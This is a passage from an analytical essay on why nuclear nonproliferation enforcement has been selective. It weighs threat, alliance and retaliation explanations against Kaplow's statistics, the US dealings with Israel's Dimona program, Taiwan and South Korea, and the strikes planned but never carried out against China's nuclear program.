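| Target belongs to the NPT | × 7.9 | × 3.4 |
| Target is allied to a nuclear power | × 0.6 | × 0.25 |
| Target has nuclear weapons | × 7.7 | × 6.9 (not statistically significant) |

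The figure of 104 for ongoing conflict is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14 to more than 700. For targets with nuclear weapons, the data are compatible with anything from a 40% cut in the odds of attack to an eightyfold rise, so they cannot show whether the weapons deter strikes. The estimate for sanctions is much more precise and fits the expectation that nuclear weapons give little protection against economic punishment.

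Kaplow's attack cases come from Fuhrmann and Kreps, so both studies have the weakness of counting plans as attacks. When Kaplow counted only attacks that took place, the treaty measures no longer had a significant effect, probably because there were too few cases to detect one. The results on sanctions come from separate data.

Even there, the theory fits the best-known exceptions badly. If belonging to few treaties makes a state look dangerous, India, Israel and Pakistan should have faced especially harsh treatment. Only four states scored lower than India in 1990, so its record offered governments too little reassurance to explain why they tolerated its program. The protective effect of having a nuclear ally suggests that alliances are a better explanation, though that effect was significant in only one of the four models for each kind of punishment.

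### Hostile regimes or universal rules

The George W. Bush administration both predicted where force would fall and justified it, treating the character of a regime as the proper basis for policy. Nicholas Burns, a senior State Department official, said of double standards that "they happen all the time", and that Washington treated law-abiding democratic friends differently from "law-breaking authoritarian governments". George Perkovich quoted him in a critical 2006 brief for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. Perkovich added that the administration's strategists paid less attention to Russia, China and Pakistan, which were not effective democracies but were "too big to transform or disarm". If that is right, the administration chose its targets by threat and then excluded those that could resist.

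Carnegie had published an alternative in March 2005. Perkovich, Mathews and colleagues (2007), in *Universal Compliance*, reissued it with a report card on what governments had done since. Cirincione (2005), in *A New Non-Proliferation Strategy*, summarized the plan for a conference in Tehran. "Compliance" meant following the rules in practice rather than signing them, and "universal" meant the rules should cover companies, individuals and every state, including those outside the NPT. The plan would have stopped any more countries from acquiring enrichment or reprocessing plants and reduced the role of existing arsenals in their owners' policies.

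The Carnegie group accepted coercion but objected to a legal system that was strict with alarming states and "lax when it suits". The Carnegie Endowment's chapter on enforcement, *Strengthening Enforcement*, kept the military options and proposed that a state leaving the NPT should lose the use of nuclear equipment it had bought from abroad. If the state refused to give it up, the Security Council or the suppliers could authorize the equipment's destruction as a last resort.

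One of its arguments is that a reactor lasts longer than a government's reputation, so a policy that excuses a friend may equip a future enemy. Washington tolerated the Shah's nuclear plans but not the Islamic Republic's, and it preferred Iraq to Iran for much of the 1980s. Nuclear material can also leak from friendly countries, and the Carnegie group thought that concentrating on three "evil" states led Washington to overlook the dangers in Pakistan.

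Another concerns cooperation between governments, which disagree about which regimes are dangerous. Perkovich predicted that Russia and China would probably refuse the sanctions needed to coerce Iran as long as they thought the real aim was to overthrow its government. But they let sanctions through for several years. Their vetoes in 2026 look more like what Perkovich expected, although by then both countries had many other quarrels with Washington.

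The two sides also disagreed about how hostile governments would behave with nuclear weapons. Cirincione thought the certainty of massive retaliation would deter Iran's leaders, like others, from using a bomb first, and that the greater danger was a chain of neighbours arming in response. Fuhrmann also considers worst-case fears unwarranted, and cites a study of more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 in which nuclear-armed states were no better at blackmail than others. If they are right, perceived threat may still explain why governments attack, but it is a poor reason to do so.

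Early assessments of the Bush policy disagreed about its results. *How Bush uncaged the nuclear beast*, published in the Los Angeles Times after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, argued that targeting regimes had backfired, since Iran and North Korea had made more nuclear progress in five years than in the previous ten. *Nonproliferation by the Numbers*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, called the accomplishments of Bush's first term remarkable and blamed the later damage on second-term diplomacy that put consensus ahead of nonproliferation. Neither shows how the Iranian and North Korean programs would have developed under another policy.

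The Carnegie plan also limited what it meant by "universal." It called the demand that India, Israel and Pakistan disarm unrealistic and proposed dropping it until their regions had durable peace and the world had made progress towards disarmament. In exchange, the three would accept the same nonproliferation obligations as the five recognized nuclear powers, but without the reward of trade in power reactors. This would have been more consistent than favoring friendly states, but it would still have let eight states keep weapons that every other state had to forgo.

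### The argument from broken promises

The legal defence of selective enforcement is that Iraq, Libya and Iran broke a treaty that India, Israel and Pakistan never signed. On this account, enforcement follows the breach and requires no judgement about which governments are wicked. Kaplow's results give the argument some support, since NPT members that sought weapons faced sanctions far more often than comparable states outside the treaty.

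The argument that enforcement follows breaches fits military force less well. When Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor, the reactor was under IAEA safeguards, and the agency did not report Iraq for non-compliance until ten years later. The agency's director general called the raid an attack on the safeguards. Romania broke the rules, and the agency reported it in 1992, but no country bombed it. A new government had by then replaced the one responsible. North Korea broke its promises and has kept its weapons. A breach may strengthen an enforcer's legal case for sanctions, but it has not reliably led to a strike.

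The argument also implies that a government that may one day want a bomb is better off staying out of the treaty, because signing would expose it to punishment that a non-signatory escapes. This incentive has little practical effect because nearly every state has already joined. The United States also sanctioned India and Pakistan in 1998, even though neither had signed.

### Fewer nuclear states than expected

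Supporters of the existing system, selective as it is, can point out that nuclear weapons have spread slowly. Kennedy feared that there would be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. There were at most seven that year, counting India, which had tested a device but not yet built an arsenal. Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the total to nine.

Kennedy's figure was a warning as well as a forecast, and later warnings also overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread. In 2005 Cirincione thought the Middle East might have two, three or five nuclear states within a decade, but it still has only one. The Los Angeles Times article suggested that North Korea's test might lead South Korea, Taiwan and Japan to reconsider their nuclear choices, but none of them has built a weapon.

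It is hard to give force much of the credit for limiting the number of nuclear states. By Kaplow's count, eighteen states besides the five recognized nuclear powers have actively sought nuclear weapons since 1940, and only four of them have arsenals today. The other fourteen include Iraq, Libya and Iran, but also countries such as South Korea and Sweden, which gave up their efforts without being bombed. American protection, pressure from allies and domestic politics all helped keep the number down, and a count of nuclear states cannot separate their effects from those of air strikes.

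## The case that enforcement follows alliances, with Israel as the test

Governments look to each other for bases, intelligence, trade and help against common enemies, and a quarrel over a nuclear program can put all of these at risk. On the alliance view, governments decide whom to punish based on these interests. In the attack rule p × B > C + r × L, needing the target's help raises C, the direct cost of acting. The same reasoning applies to sanctions, which rarely provoke retaliation but can lose the enforcer a partner.

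The view also predicts that enforcers will treat a country differently when their own needs change, even if the country's nuclear program and government stay the same. Washington's suspension of sanctions on Pakistan in 1981 is the standard example.

The Indian strategist Brahma Chellaney made the critics' case in *America's double standard on nuclear Islamism* (April 2026), which compares Iran with Pakistan. Both are authoritarian Islamic republics with links to terrorist groups. The US intelligence agencies' 2026 annual threat assessment named Pakistan for the first time among the countries whose missiles and nuclear programs threaten the United States itself, yet Pakistan remains one of 19 "major non-NATO allies". Chellaney concluded that the dividing line is "not ideology but alignment".

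The comparison between Pakistan and Iran is a problem for the threat view, because Washington's treatment of Pakistan does not match its official assessment of the country. It is less of a problem for the retaliation view, since Pakistan has the bomb and Iran does not. Israel is a clearer test, because Washington had no reason to fear Israeli retaliation and knew about Israel's nuclear program for years before Israel had a weapon.

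### Kennedy and the visits to Dimona

Israel secretly began building its nuclear site at Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958. American intelligence identified the site only in December 1960. US scientists toured it in 1961 and 1962, but Cohen and Burr, in *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*, describe the tours as stage-managed.

In January 1963 American analysts estimated that the Dimona reactor, run at full capacity, could produce enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. In April President Kennedy demanded that American scientists visit twice a year. With less frequent visits, Israel could have removed the reactor's fuel every six months, the best schedule for making weapons-grade plutonium.

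The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified records, released the letters that followed. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion avoided the demand, warned of "another Holocaust" and asked for a security guarantee. Kennedy refused because he thought a guarantee would damage American relations with the Arab states. On 15 June he wrote that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about Dimona. Ben-Gurion resigned before the ambassador could deliver the letter, so Kennedy sent nearly the same text to his successor, Levi Eshkol. After more than six weeks Eshkol accepted regular visits in principle but avoided committing to two a year.

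American scientists then visited once a year from 1964 to 1969, but the visits did little to slow the program. An official of the US Atomic Energy Commission had warned in 1963 that visitors without access to the plant's internal records could not account for its nuclear material, and so could not rule out military use. President Johnson at first tried to attach nuclear conditions to arms sales but, as the historian Jeremy Salt writes, Israel met none of the conditions that Washington considered vital.

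In his letters, Kennedy threatened the US friendship with Israel over its pursuit of the bomb, which is evidence against any claim that the United States simply ignored a friend's nuclear program. But neither he nor Johnson carried out the threat, and by late 1966 Israel had reached the nuclear threshold.

### The understanding of 1969

The United States had its last serious chance to pressure Israel when it sold Israel F-4 Phantom jets. Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, told the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, that the physical presence of a weapon would break the promise. Rabin replied that a country introduced a weapon only by testing and announcing it. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) reports that this answer convinced Warnke that Israel already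 had the bomb.

Richard Nixon became president two months later. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told two aides that any country with major security problems would try to get the bomb and that the United States should not interfere. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird disagreed and wanted Israel's program stopped "if at all possible". Joseph Sisco, who handled the Middle East at the State Department, shared Laird's alarm but doubted that anything short of threatening the whole relationship with Israel would work. He wrote in April 1969 that such a threat would cause a political storm at home and that merely withholding weapons would be futile.

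Kissinger ordered a secret policy review, which led to a recommendation that Washington ask Israel to sign the NPT by the end of the year and promise not to possess nuclear weapons. The memorandum left Nixon to decide whether to threaten to withhold the Phantom jets, and whether to carry out the threat. By mid-July Nixon was "leery" of using the jets as leverage. On 29 July the deputies at the State and Defense Departments told Rabin that the Israeli program was "a direct threat to United States national security", but the only pressure they could apply was to refuse a request to deliver the jets a month early.

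Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone on 26 September. No record of the conversation has surfaced, so historians reconstruct it from later documents. Kissinger wrote afterwards that Nixon had stressed that Israel should "make no visible introduction of nuclear weapons or undertake a nuclear test program". This was close to Rabin's definition. Israel would neither test a weapon nor declare that it had one, and the United States would stop pressing it to disarm. In October Rabin answered the three questions the deputies had put to him in July.

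| American question | Israeli answer |
|---|---|
| Will Israel promise not to possess nuclear weapons? | It "will not become a nuclear power" |
| Will it promise not to deploy strategic missiles? | Not until at least 1972 |
| Will it sign the NPT? | The next government will consider it |

Kissinger asked Rabin how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons. Rabin said only that Israel preferred its own wording. Kissinger recommended accepting that wording anyway, because it gave the administration "a rationale for standing down". In February 1970 Rabin told him that Israel did not intend to sign the treaty.

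Fear of retaliation cannot explain this outcome, since Israel was not going to attack the United States over a delayed shipment of aircraft. The threat view explains it somewhat better, because American officials did not expect Israel to use the bomb against them. But they did think it could help draw the United States into a confrontation with the Soviet Union and encourage other countries to arm. B was therefore well above zero, but Nixon would not risk the political damage of withholding the jets.

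In July, when Nixon decided not to use the jets as leverage, his advisers still thought they could stop Israel from assembling a weapon. By September the State Department believed that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb", so pressure may by then have been too late to succeed. "Alliance" is also a loose description, because Israel had no defence treaty with the United States and much of the trouble Sisco foresaw was in American domestic politics.

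### Ambiguity after 1969

Israel has kept its side of the understanding by neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. Cohen and Burr write that it avoided any public display of its nuclear capability even in the worst hours of the 1973 war. American officials also avoided acknowledging the weapons. In 1975 the State Department refused to agree with the CIA's estimate that Israel had the bomb, even in a classified congressional hearing.

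The hardest episode to judge came on 22 September 1979, when an American Vela satellite, designed to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. Many people suspected a South African test with Israeli help. A panel of scientists convened by the White House concluded that the signal probably did not come from a nuclear explosion, but some government experts disagreed, and the question is still disputed. An Israeli test would have broken the 1969 understanding and exposed Israel to penalties under the Glenn Amendment. The Carter administration therefore had a reason to prefer a non-nuclear explanation, but this does not prove that it hid a test.

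Ambiguity also has a legal use, since the president can more easily avoid the finding that triggers American sanctions if a government never tests or declares a weapon. Miller and Scheinman report the argument that secrecy also helps nonproliferation, because an open Israeli arsenal would give neighbouring states more reason to build their own. They add that it has helped Israel get advanced conventional arms from American officials, who worried that it might otherwise rely on nuclear weapons. But secrecy also makes limits on the program harder to negotiate, because the program officially does not exist. The first Bush administration and the Clinton administration tried to interest Israel in a treaty ending the production of material for bombs, but did not push hard.

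The 2026 war with Iran revived the complaint. The peace researcher Ashok Swain pointed out in *Who can(not) have a nuclear weapon* that Israel had about 90 warheads and no international inspectors at its nuclear facilities, yet no coalition had demanded that it disarm. American intelligence agencies, by contrast, had repeatedly concluded that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. Swain extended the charge to Europe, noting that France had supplied technology for Dimona and West Germany had secretly paid for much of the project.

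Swain also contrasted Israel with India, which faced sanctions after its 1998 tests. But India tested openly and Israel did not, and American law treats those cases differently, which explains part of the difference. His claim that Washington has applied its sanctions laws selectively "against rivals and adversaries" is too broad, because Washington put some of its heaviest nonproliferation pressure of the 1970s on its own allies.

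### South Korea and Taiwan

President Park Chung-hee of South Korea reportedly ordered his scientists to build nuclear bombs by 1977, according to a secret report to Kissinger that appears in the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part I* (2017). Park's government was trying to buy a reprocessing plant for plutonium. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott* asked Kissinger whether to keep trying to stop the purchase or to rely on South Korea's treaty obligations, IAEA safeguards and controls by supplier countries.

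History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* credits American political pressure and help from the Canadian and French governments with stopping the plant. *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon 2008), a report on South Korean foreign ministry documents, says Park dropped his weapons plan in early 1976 because of strong American opposition. But Hayes and Moon, in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, date the failed effort from 1972 to 1978, so Park may still have wanted nuclear weapons after he gave up the plant.

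Taiwan was more persistent. In 1972 the CIA judged that it meant to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device, though probably not to build a stockpile. A research reactor from Canada would provide enough plutonium for two weapons a year. Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, describes confrontations in three successive years:

- In 1976 Washington protested against secret efforts to acquire reprocessing technology, and Taiwan promised to stop all such work.
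- In 1977 inspectors found suspicious activity at Taiwan's main nuclear research institute. The State Department demanded that the institute redirect its research towards power generation, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo agreed.
- In 1978 an American team found signs of a secret uranium-enrichment program. Chiang then declared that Taiwan had "no intention whatsoever" of developing nuclear weapons.

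Chiang complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". The work continued despite his government's promises. By the 1980s, Taiwan wanted to be able to build a bomb within a few months of deciding to, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019). The aim was to shorten the period in which it could be stopped, and a few months would presumably have been too little time for either China or the United States to intervene. Taiwan was hiding the work from the United States, its protector, as well as from China.

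The plan failed because the institute's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, had been passing information to the CIA, as Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* recounts. Chang left for the United States in January 1988. American officials then visited the institute and found a hot cell, a shielded chamber for handling highly radioactive material. The hot cell broke Taiwan's earlier promises, but Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. Washington insisted that Taiwan dismantle the hot cell and shut down the reactor, and Taiwan also handed over the reactor's heavy water.

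### Why dependence gives leverage

South Korea and Taiwan rule out the simple version of the alliance view, in which the United States excuses its friends. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller (not the Marvin Miller who wrote with Scheinman) argues that a threat of American sanctions deters a government if it believes the threat and has a lot to lose. Friendship with the United States can therefore make a country easier to deter, because a country that relies on American trade, aid or troops has more to lose than an adversary that already lives without them.

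Congress made the threat of sanctions more believable with laws passed in the late 1970s. After that, Miller argues, leaders who depended on Washington chose not to start weapons programs. The countries that went ahead were mostly those that sanctions could hardly hurt, so sanctions against them usually failed. This would explain why sanctions succeeded in only three of the 22 cases in which a weapons program had already begun. Fuhrmann, in a roundtable on Miller's work by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), compares judging sanctions by such cases to judging speed limits by counting tickets while ignoring the drivers who slowed down. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programs before the new laws, when they had less reason to expect punishment, and changed course once the pressure became real.

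Iran is a useful comparison because its dependence on the United States changed. Miller finds in *Stopping the Bomb* that the threat of sanctions helped persuade Iran to scale back its nuclear plans in the 1970s, when it was an American client. After the 1979 revolution ended relations with Washington, Iran resumed the search for a weapon, and two decades of American sanctions failed to stop it. The Belfer Center's *Roundtable* notes that Washington had little leverage over India during the Cold War, when India was neither an ally nor an adversary.

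Other changes in the 1970s could have had the same effect as sanctions. The NPT took effect in 1970, and the main nuclear exporters began coordinating their controls a few years later. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started weapons programs between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was already in force. He also argues that export controls should have restrained countries outside the American camp as well. Several other countries have started programs since the late 1970s, but no country firmly aligned with the United States has. Miller concedes that he has limited evidence from inside the governments that gave way, so he often infers their reasons from their actions.

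Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* uses West Germany's pursuit of nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1969 to argue that a protector may have to threaten to leave an ally, as well as protecting it, to stop it from seeking the bomb. The usual theory is that a guarantee of protection removes the ally's need for nuclear weapons. In Gerzhoy's account, the threat works if the ally depends on its protector's forces and believes that protection will continue if it complies. Twelve of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, so protection alone often wasn't enough (Miller 2016, *Article Review 50*). Gerzhoy's theory may also explain why Kennedy's pressure on Israel achieved so little. Kennedy threatened to withdraw support but refused the guarantee that might have made giving up the bomb acceptable.

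The United States never had to bomb South Korea or Taiwan because it could use this leverage to stop their nuclear weapons programs. A count of air strikes therefore overstates how leniently friendly states were treated. The same problem affects Kaplow's finding that states allied to a nuclear power were less likely to be attacked, since some of those states may have come under private pressure instead.

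The historian Jayita Sarkar, another contributor to the roundtable, thinks Miller gives American policy too much credit. Sarkar lists the exceptions, including Carter's approval of nuclear fuel for India, the tolerance of Pakistan's program during the Afghan war, and Washington's silence after the 1979 flash. Sarkar argues that if geopolitical interests always decide whether the United States acts, its policy is selective whatever officials intend. Miller accepts that enforcement has been uneven but says it became much stricter after China's first nuclear test in 1964. Before then, Washington rarely threatened sanctions and even considered helping France get the bomb.

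Andrew Coe argues that if the United States had allowed its friends to acquire nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have helped its own friends do the same, leaving both superpowers worse off. On this view, the United States had a self-interested reason to coerce its friends. Kennedy, for example, feared that Israel's reactor at Dimona would lead Egypt to seek Soviet help with nuclear weapons.

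Washington also tolerated nuclear programs in other friendly states. Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, conclude that it tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, then settled for limits on testing, public declarations and the transfer of nuclear material. Rabinowitz, in *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, calls the 1969 understanding the first of three such Cold War deals. These findings contradict the claim that Washington never objected, but they are consistent with much of the alliance view. When prevention failed, friendly states got a quiet bargain, while North Korea remains under sanctions two decades after its first test.

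### What separated Israel from Taiwan

Taiwan needed American protection against China, a far larger enemy with nuclear weapons. Israel had no American security guarantee to lose, but by 1969 it wanted American aircraft, which gave Washington some leverage. Nixon chose not to use it. Dependence on the United States therefore helps explain why Taiwan gave in, but not why Nixon did not press Israel harder.

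Nixon's other aims explain more. After his visit to Beijing in 1972, a Taiwanese bomb could have damaged the new relationship with China and dragged the United States into a crisis over the island. Burr notes that the administration generally treated proliferation as a low priority before India's 1974 test but watched Taiwan closely for this reason. Within four years, Nixon accepted Israel's bomb and opposed Taiwan's first steps towards one, although both were friends of the United States. This supports the alliance view only if "alliance" covers everything the enforcer wants, including what it wants from countries other than the target.

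Timing also mattered, because Washington confronted Taiwan before Taiwan had separated any plutonium, whereas Israel may already have had a bomb when Nixon met Meir. American officials also learned more about Taiwan's program from inspections and an informant than they had ever learned about Israel's from the annual visits to Dimona. Taiwan's authoritarian leaders could abandon the work without answering to voters, and Taiwan lacked Israel's unique support in American politics.

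With so many interests to choose from, a historian can find one to fit almost any decision after the fact. A fair test needs evidence that officials weighed those interests beforehand. Sisco's memorandum is such evidence. Written three months before Nixon declined to use the jets as leverage, it described the political damage that confronting Israel would cause. The State Department's request for an intelligence estimate on Taiwan, made within months of Nixon's trip to Beijing, is weaker evidence. Burr thinks the new China policy may have prompted the request, but no reason appears in the surviving records.

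## Great powers: strikes planned against China and never carried out

Critics often say that great powers are exempt from enforcement. The claim is best tested on great powers that another state considered attacking. American officials talked of preventive war against the Soviet Union in its first years as a nuclear power, and in 1963 and 1964 they planned strikes on China's nuclear plants. In 1969, Soviet officials threatened China's nuclear program. None of these cases led to an attack. Many of the American papers on China are now public, so historians can see what officials feared before they decided.

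### Preventive war against the Soviet Union

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Some Americans wanted to attack while the Soviet arsenal was still small, and Fuhrmann notes calls for such strikes during the 1950s. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech. Days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

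NSC-68, a secret policy review that Truman's advisers finished in April 1950, gives two main reasons against a preventive war against the Soviet Union. The first is that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. The second is that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The Eisenhower administration later rejected preventive war too.

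The first reason supports a broad version of the retaliation view, because the Soviet army made war look too dangerous even without a large Soviet nuclear arsenal. That army was already in central Europe during the four years when the Soviet Union had no bomb.

### The options against China

Mao Zedong authorized a nuclear weapons program in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. The next year, he told the Communist Party's Politburo, "If we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing" (Burr 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*). The Soviet Union helped at first but began to withdraw its aid in 1959.

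Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified papers to trace more than a year of planning at the Pentagon and the CIA for an attack on China's nuclear program. The papers contradict McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who later dismissed the American discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent." In January 1963 Kennedy told the National Security Council that the Chinese would be "our major antagonists of the late 60's and beyond." A colleague recalled him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could take out their nuclear plants.

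The Pentagon first asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how to make China sign a nuclear test ban. In April 1963, they listed sabotage or invasion by Taiwan's forces, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, air attacks on China's nuclear plants, and a tactical nuclear strike on a Chinese target. But General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, called open military force "unrealistic." He warned that China might sign under pressure and then break its promise, and that an American attack without Soviet approval would probably lead to retaliation and escalation.

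That July the Pentagon asked for a plan for a non-nuclear air attack that would delay the Chinese program as much as possible. The chiefs finished one in December. It needed many sorties, which is probably why the chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. Burr and Richelson think civilian officials ignored the suggestion.

In September 1963, Chiang Ching-kuo of Taiwan visited Washington and proposed another method, a commando raid. As premier in the 1970s, he would himself face American demands to end Taiwan's nuclear work. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men to Baotou, a nuclear site deep in northern China, without being shot down. He wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The CIA and Chiang still agreed to set up a group to study sabotage.

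### The approach to Moscow

LeMay had advised that Soviet cooperation could "well be the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence" by China. China and the Soviet Union were by then quarrelling openly, and Kennedy hoped to use the split. At a White House meeting in June 1963, William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, said the United States could deal with China if Moscow cooperated, even if that took "an accidental drop" on the nuclear plants. The government cut the "accidental drop" remark when it first published the record, as the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) shows.

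The Soviet Union wanted a concession in return for its cooperation. It objected to a planned NATO missile force that would give West Germany a role in nuclear decisions. Kennedy raised the possibility of giving up the force, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk replied that the allies were too deeply involved.

In July Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow to finish the test ban treaty and to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. The Chinese program was so sensitive a subject that Harriman planned to raise it with Khrushchev alone, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy wanted a strike or was only exploring the idea.

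Khrushchev would not discuss it. He said that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained," because countries without such weapons shouted the loudest. Burr and Richelson suggest he had another reason to refuse, since he could hardly plot with Washington against a fellow communist state, especially just after Chinese delegates had broken off talks in Moscow.

### What a Chinese bomb would change

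Kennedy called a nuclear-armed China a menace before anyone in his government had studied the problem thoroughly. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made a thorough study in 1963 and concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter the military balance in Asia. Because American forces could devastate China while China could not reach the United States, its leaders were "exceedingly unlikely" to use nuclear weapons first unless someone attacked the mainland. Johnson worried more that China's neighbours would lose confidence in American protection, so he proposed reassuring them and keeping strong conventional forces nearby.

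In *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action*, a top secret study dated 14 April, Johnson (1964) then examined whether to attack China and found serious problems with every method.

| Method | Main objections |
|---|---|
| Open US air attack without nuclear weapons | Lasting destruction would take a heavy attack, and the political cost would be high without Chinese aggression |
| Bombing by Taiwan | Taiwan lacked the aircraft, and Washington could not hide its help |
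| Agents on the ground in China | The United States had none it could use |
| A 100-man sabotage team dropped from Taiwan | It could damage a plant but not destroy it, and China might strike Taiwan |

Even a successful attack would gain "perhaps four to five" years, after which Washington would have to decide whether to bomb the rebuilt plants under worse conditions. For a more lasting effect, it would have to destroy China's research institutes, which photographs could not reliably identify, and probably kill its nuclear scientists and engineers too. Johnson also saw that the opportunity would shrink. Once China had a stockpile, an attacker would need to hit its airfields and missile sites as well, and other countries would increasingly see China as a legitimate nuclear power.

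Johnson thought a treaty could not justify force by establishing that no new country had a right to nuclear weapons. France would probably refuse to join, the Soviet Union would not accept a rule aimed at China alone, and the existing nuclear powers would look hypocritical if they kept making bomb material. Even an agreement on economic sanctions would create "strong presumptions" against an American attack, because governments would have chosen a milder penalty. The idea of a treaty survived anyway, and Rusk told Canada's foreign minister in December 1963 that American interest in a nonproliferation agreement was "95%" because of China.

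Other officials thought Johnson was too relaxed. Bundy complained that a summary of Johnson's work "defused the issue too much." He also wrote beside one proposal for preventive action that he was for it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* presents the note as support for a possible strike, but Burr and Richelson more cautiously say he may have meant only that he was for more study. A Pentagon office warned in October 1964 that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might threaten 100 million American lives. George Rathjens of the arms control agency argued that Johnson had undervalued the effect a successful strike would have on other countries thinking of building a bomb.

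By then a smaller group had made the decision. On 15 September 1964 Rusk, Bundy, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and CIA director John McCone agreed that they would rather let China test than take "unprovoked unilateral" military action. If war with China broke out for some other reason, they might attack the nuclear plants. They also wanted to ask Moscow about a joint warning or even a joint strike. President Johnson approved all this the same day. Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador ten days later and found him resigned to a Chinese bomb. China tested one on 16 October.

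### What protected China before it had a bomb

China had no formal privilege in 1964. Taiwan's government held China's seat on the Security Council until 1971, so Beijing had no veto, and the United States did not recognize the Communist government. China later became one of the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT because it had tested a weapon before the treaty's 1967 cutoff. It gained this legal exemption because it had not been attacked, so the exemption cannot explain the decision not to attack.

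Poor intelligence made an attack less attractive. The State Department's July estimate, *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), says that gaps in the information "remain substantial." The gaps were worse than officials knew. Analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and thought Baotou had a reactor to make it, but the bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. That plant was already producing enriched uranium by January 1964, although Robert Johnson still believed it was incomplete. A commando raid on Baotou that spring would probably not have stopped the October test.

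The judgment that a Chinese bomb was tolerable also mattered, but it is hard to say how much. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) gives Robert Johnson's work much credit in its title. A short summary reached the president in May 1964. Rusk liked the analysis, and one White House aide thought it removed much of the reason to attack. But Burr and Richelson found no sign that the president read the full study of strikes, and they consider his wish to avoid war with China more important. He was also weeks from an election, running as the peace candidate.

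China's size and conventional strength gave him good reason for caution. Its army had fought American forces to a stalemate in Korea a decade earlier. The nuclear plants lay far inland, so China might mistake an attack on them for the start of a wider war, and it could respond by striking Taiwan or American bases. Robert Johnson thought Soviet military retaliation very unlikely and the danger to Taiwan limited. But an attack would have delayed China's nuclear program by only a few years, which was too little to justify even a limited risk.

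The conditions attached to the September decision suggest that the political and military risks of a strike weighed heavily. Soviet consent would have made a strike less risky and less isolating, but it would not have revealed hidden Chinese plants or made a Chinese bomb more dangerous. A war already under way would also have reduced the added risks. If the president's advisers had thought a Chinese bomb harmless, they would have had little reason to keep open the option of striking in either case.

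### The Soviet threats of 1969

Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the Ussuri River in March 1969 and in Xinjiang in August. China had by then tested a hydrogen bomb, though it had no missile that could reach Moscow. An unofficial Soviet radio broadcast carried a nuclear threat in March, and in August Moscow threatened China's nuclear program. That month Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. American officials had raised the idea of such an attack with the Soviets in 1964.

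Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to put their nuclear forces on full alert, the only time China has done so, and to leave Beijing by October (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet*, 2023). Border talks began that month, and the crisis passed.

The Soviet government's reasons for holding back are much less clear than the American ones. A surviving Chinese nuclear weapon could have destroyed a Soviet city in Asia, and under the retaliation view's decision rule that risk is enough to stop an attack. But The National Interest's *In 1969, Russia and China Nearly Went to Nuclear War* points out that China also had the world's largest army, much of it within reach of the border. An attack could therefore have led to a very long war even if no Chinese nuclear weapon survived. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow ever meant to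 strike. If it wanted only to frighten China into talks, it succeeded, and we can learn little about deterrence from the episode.

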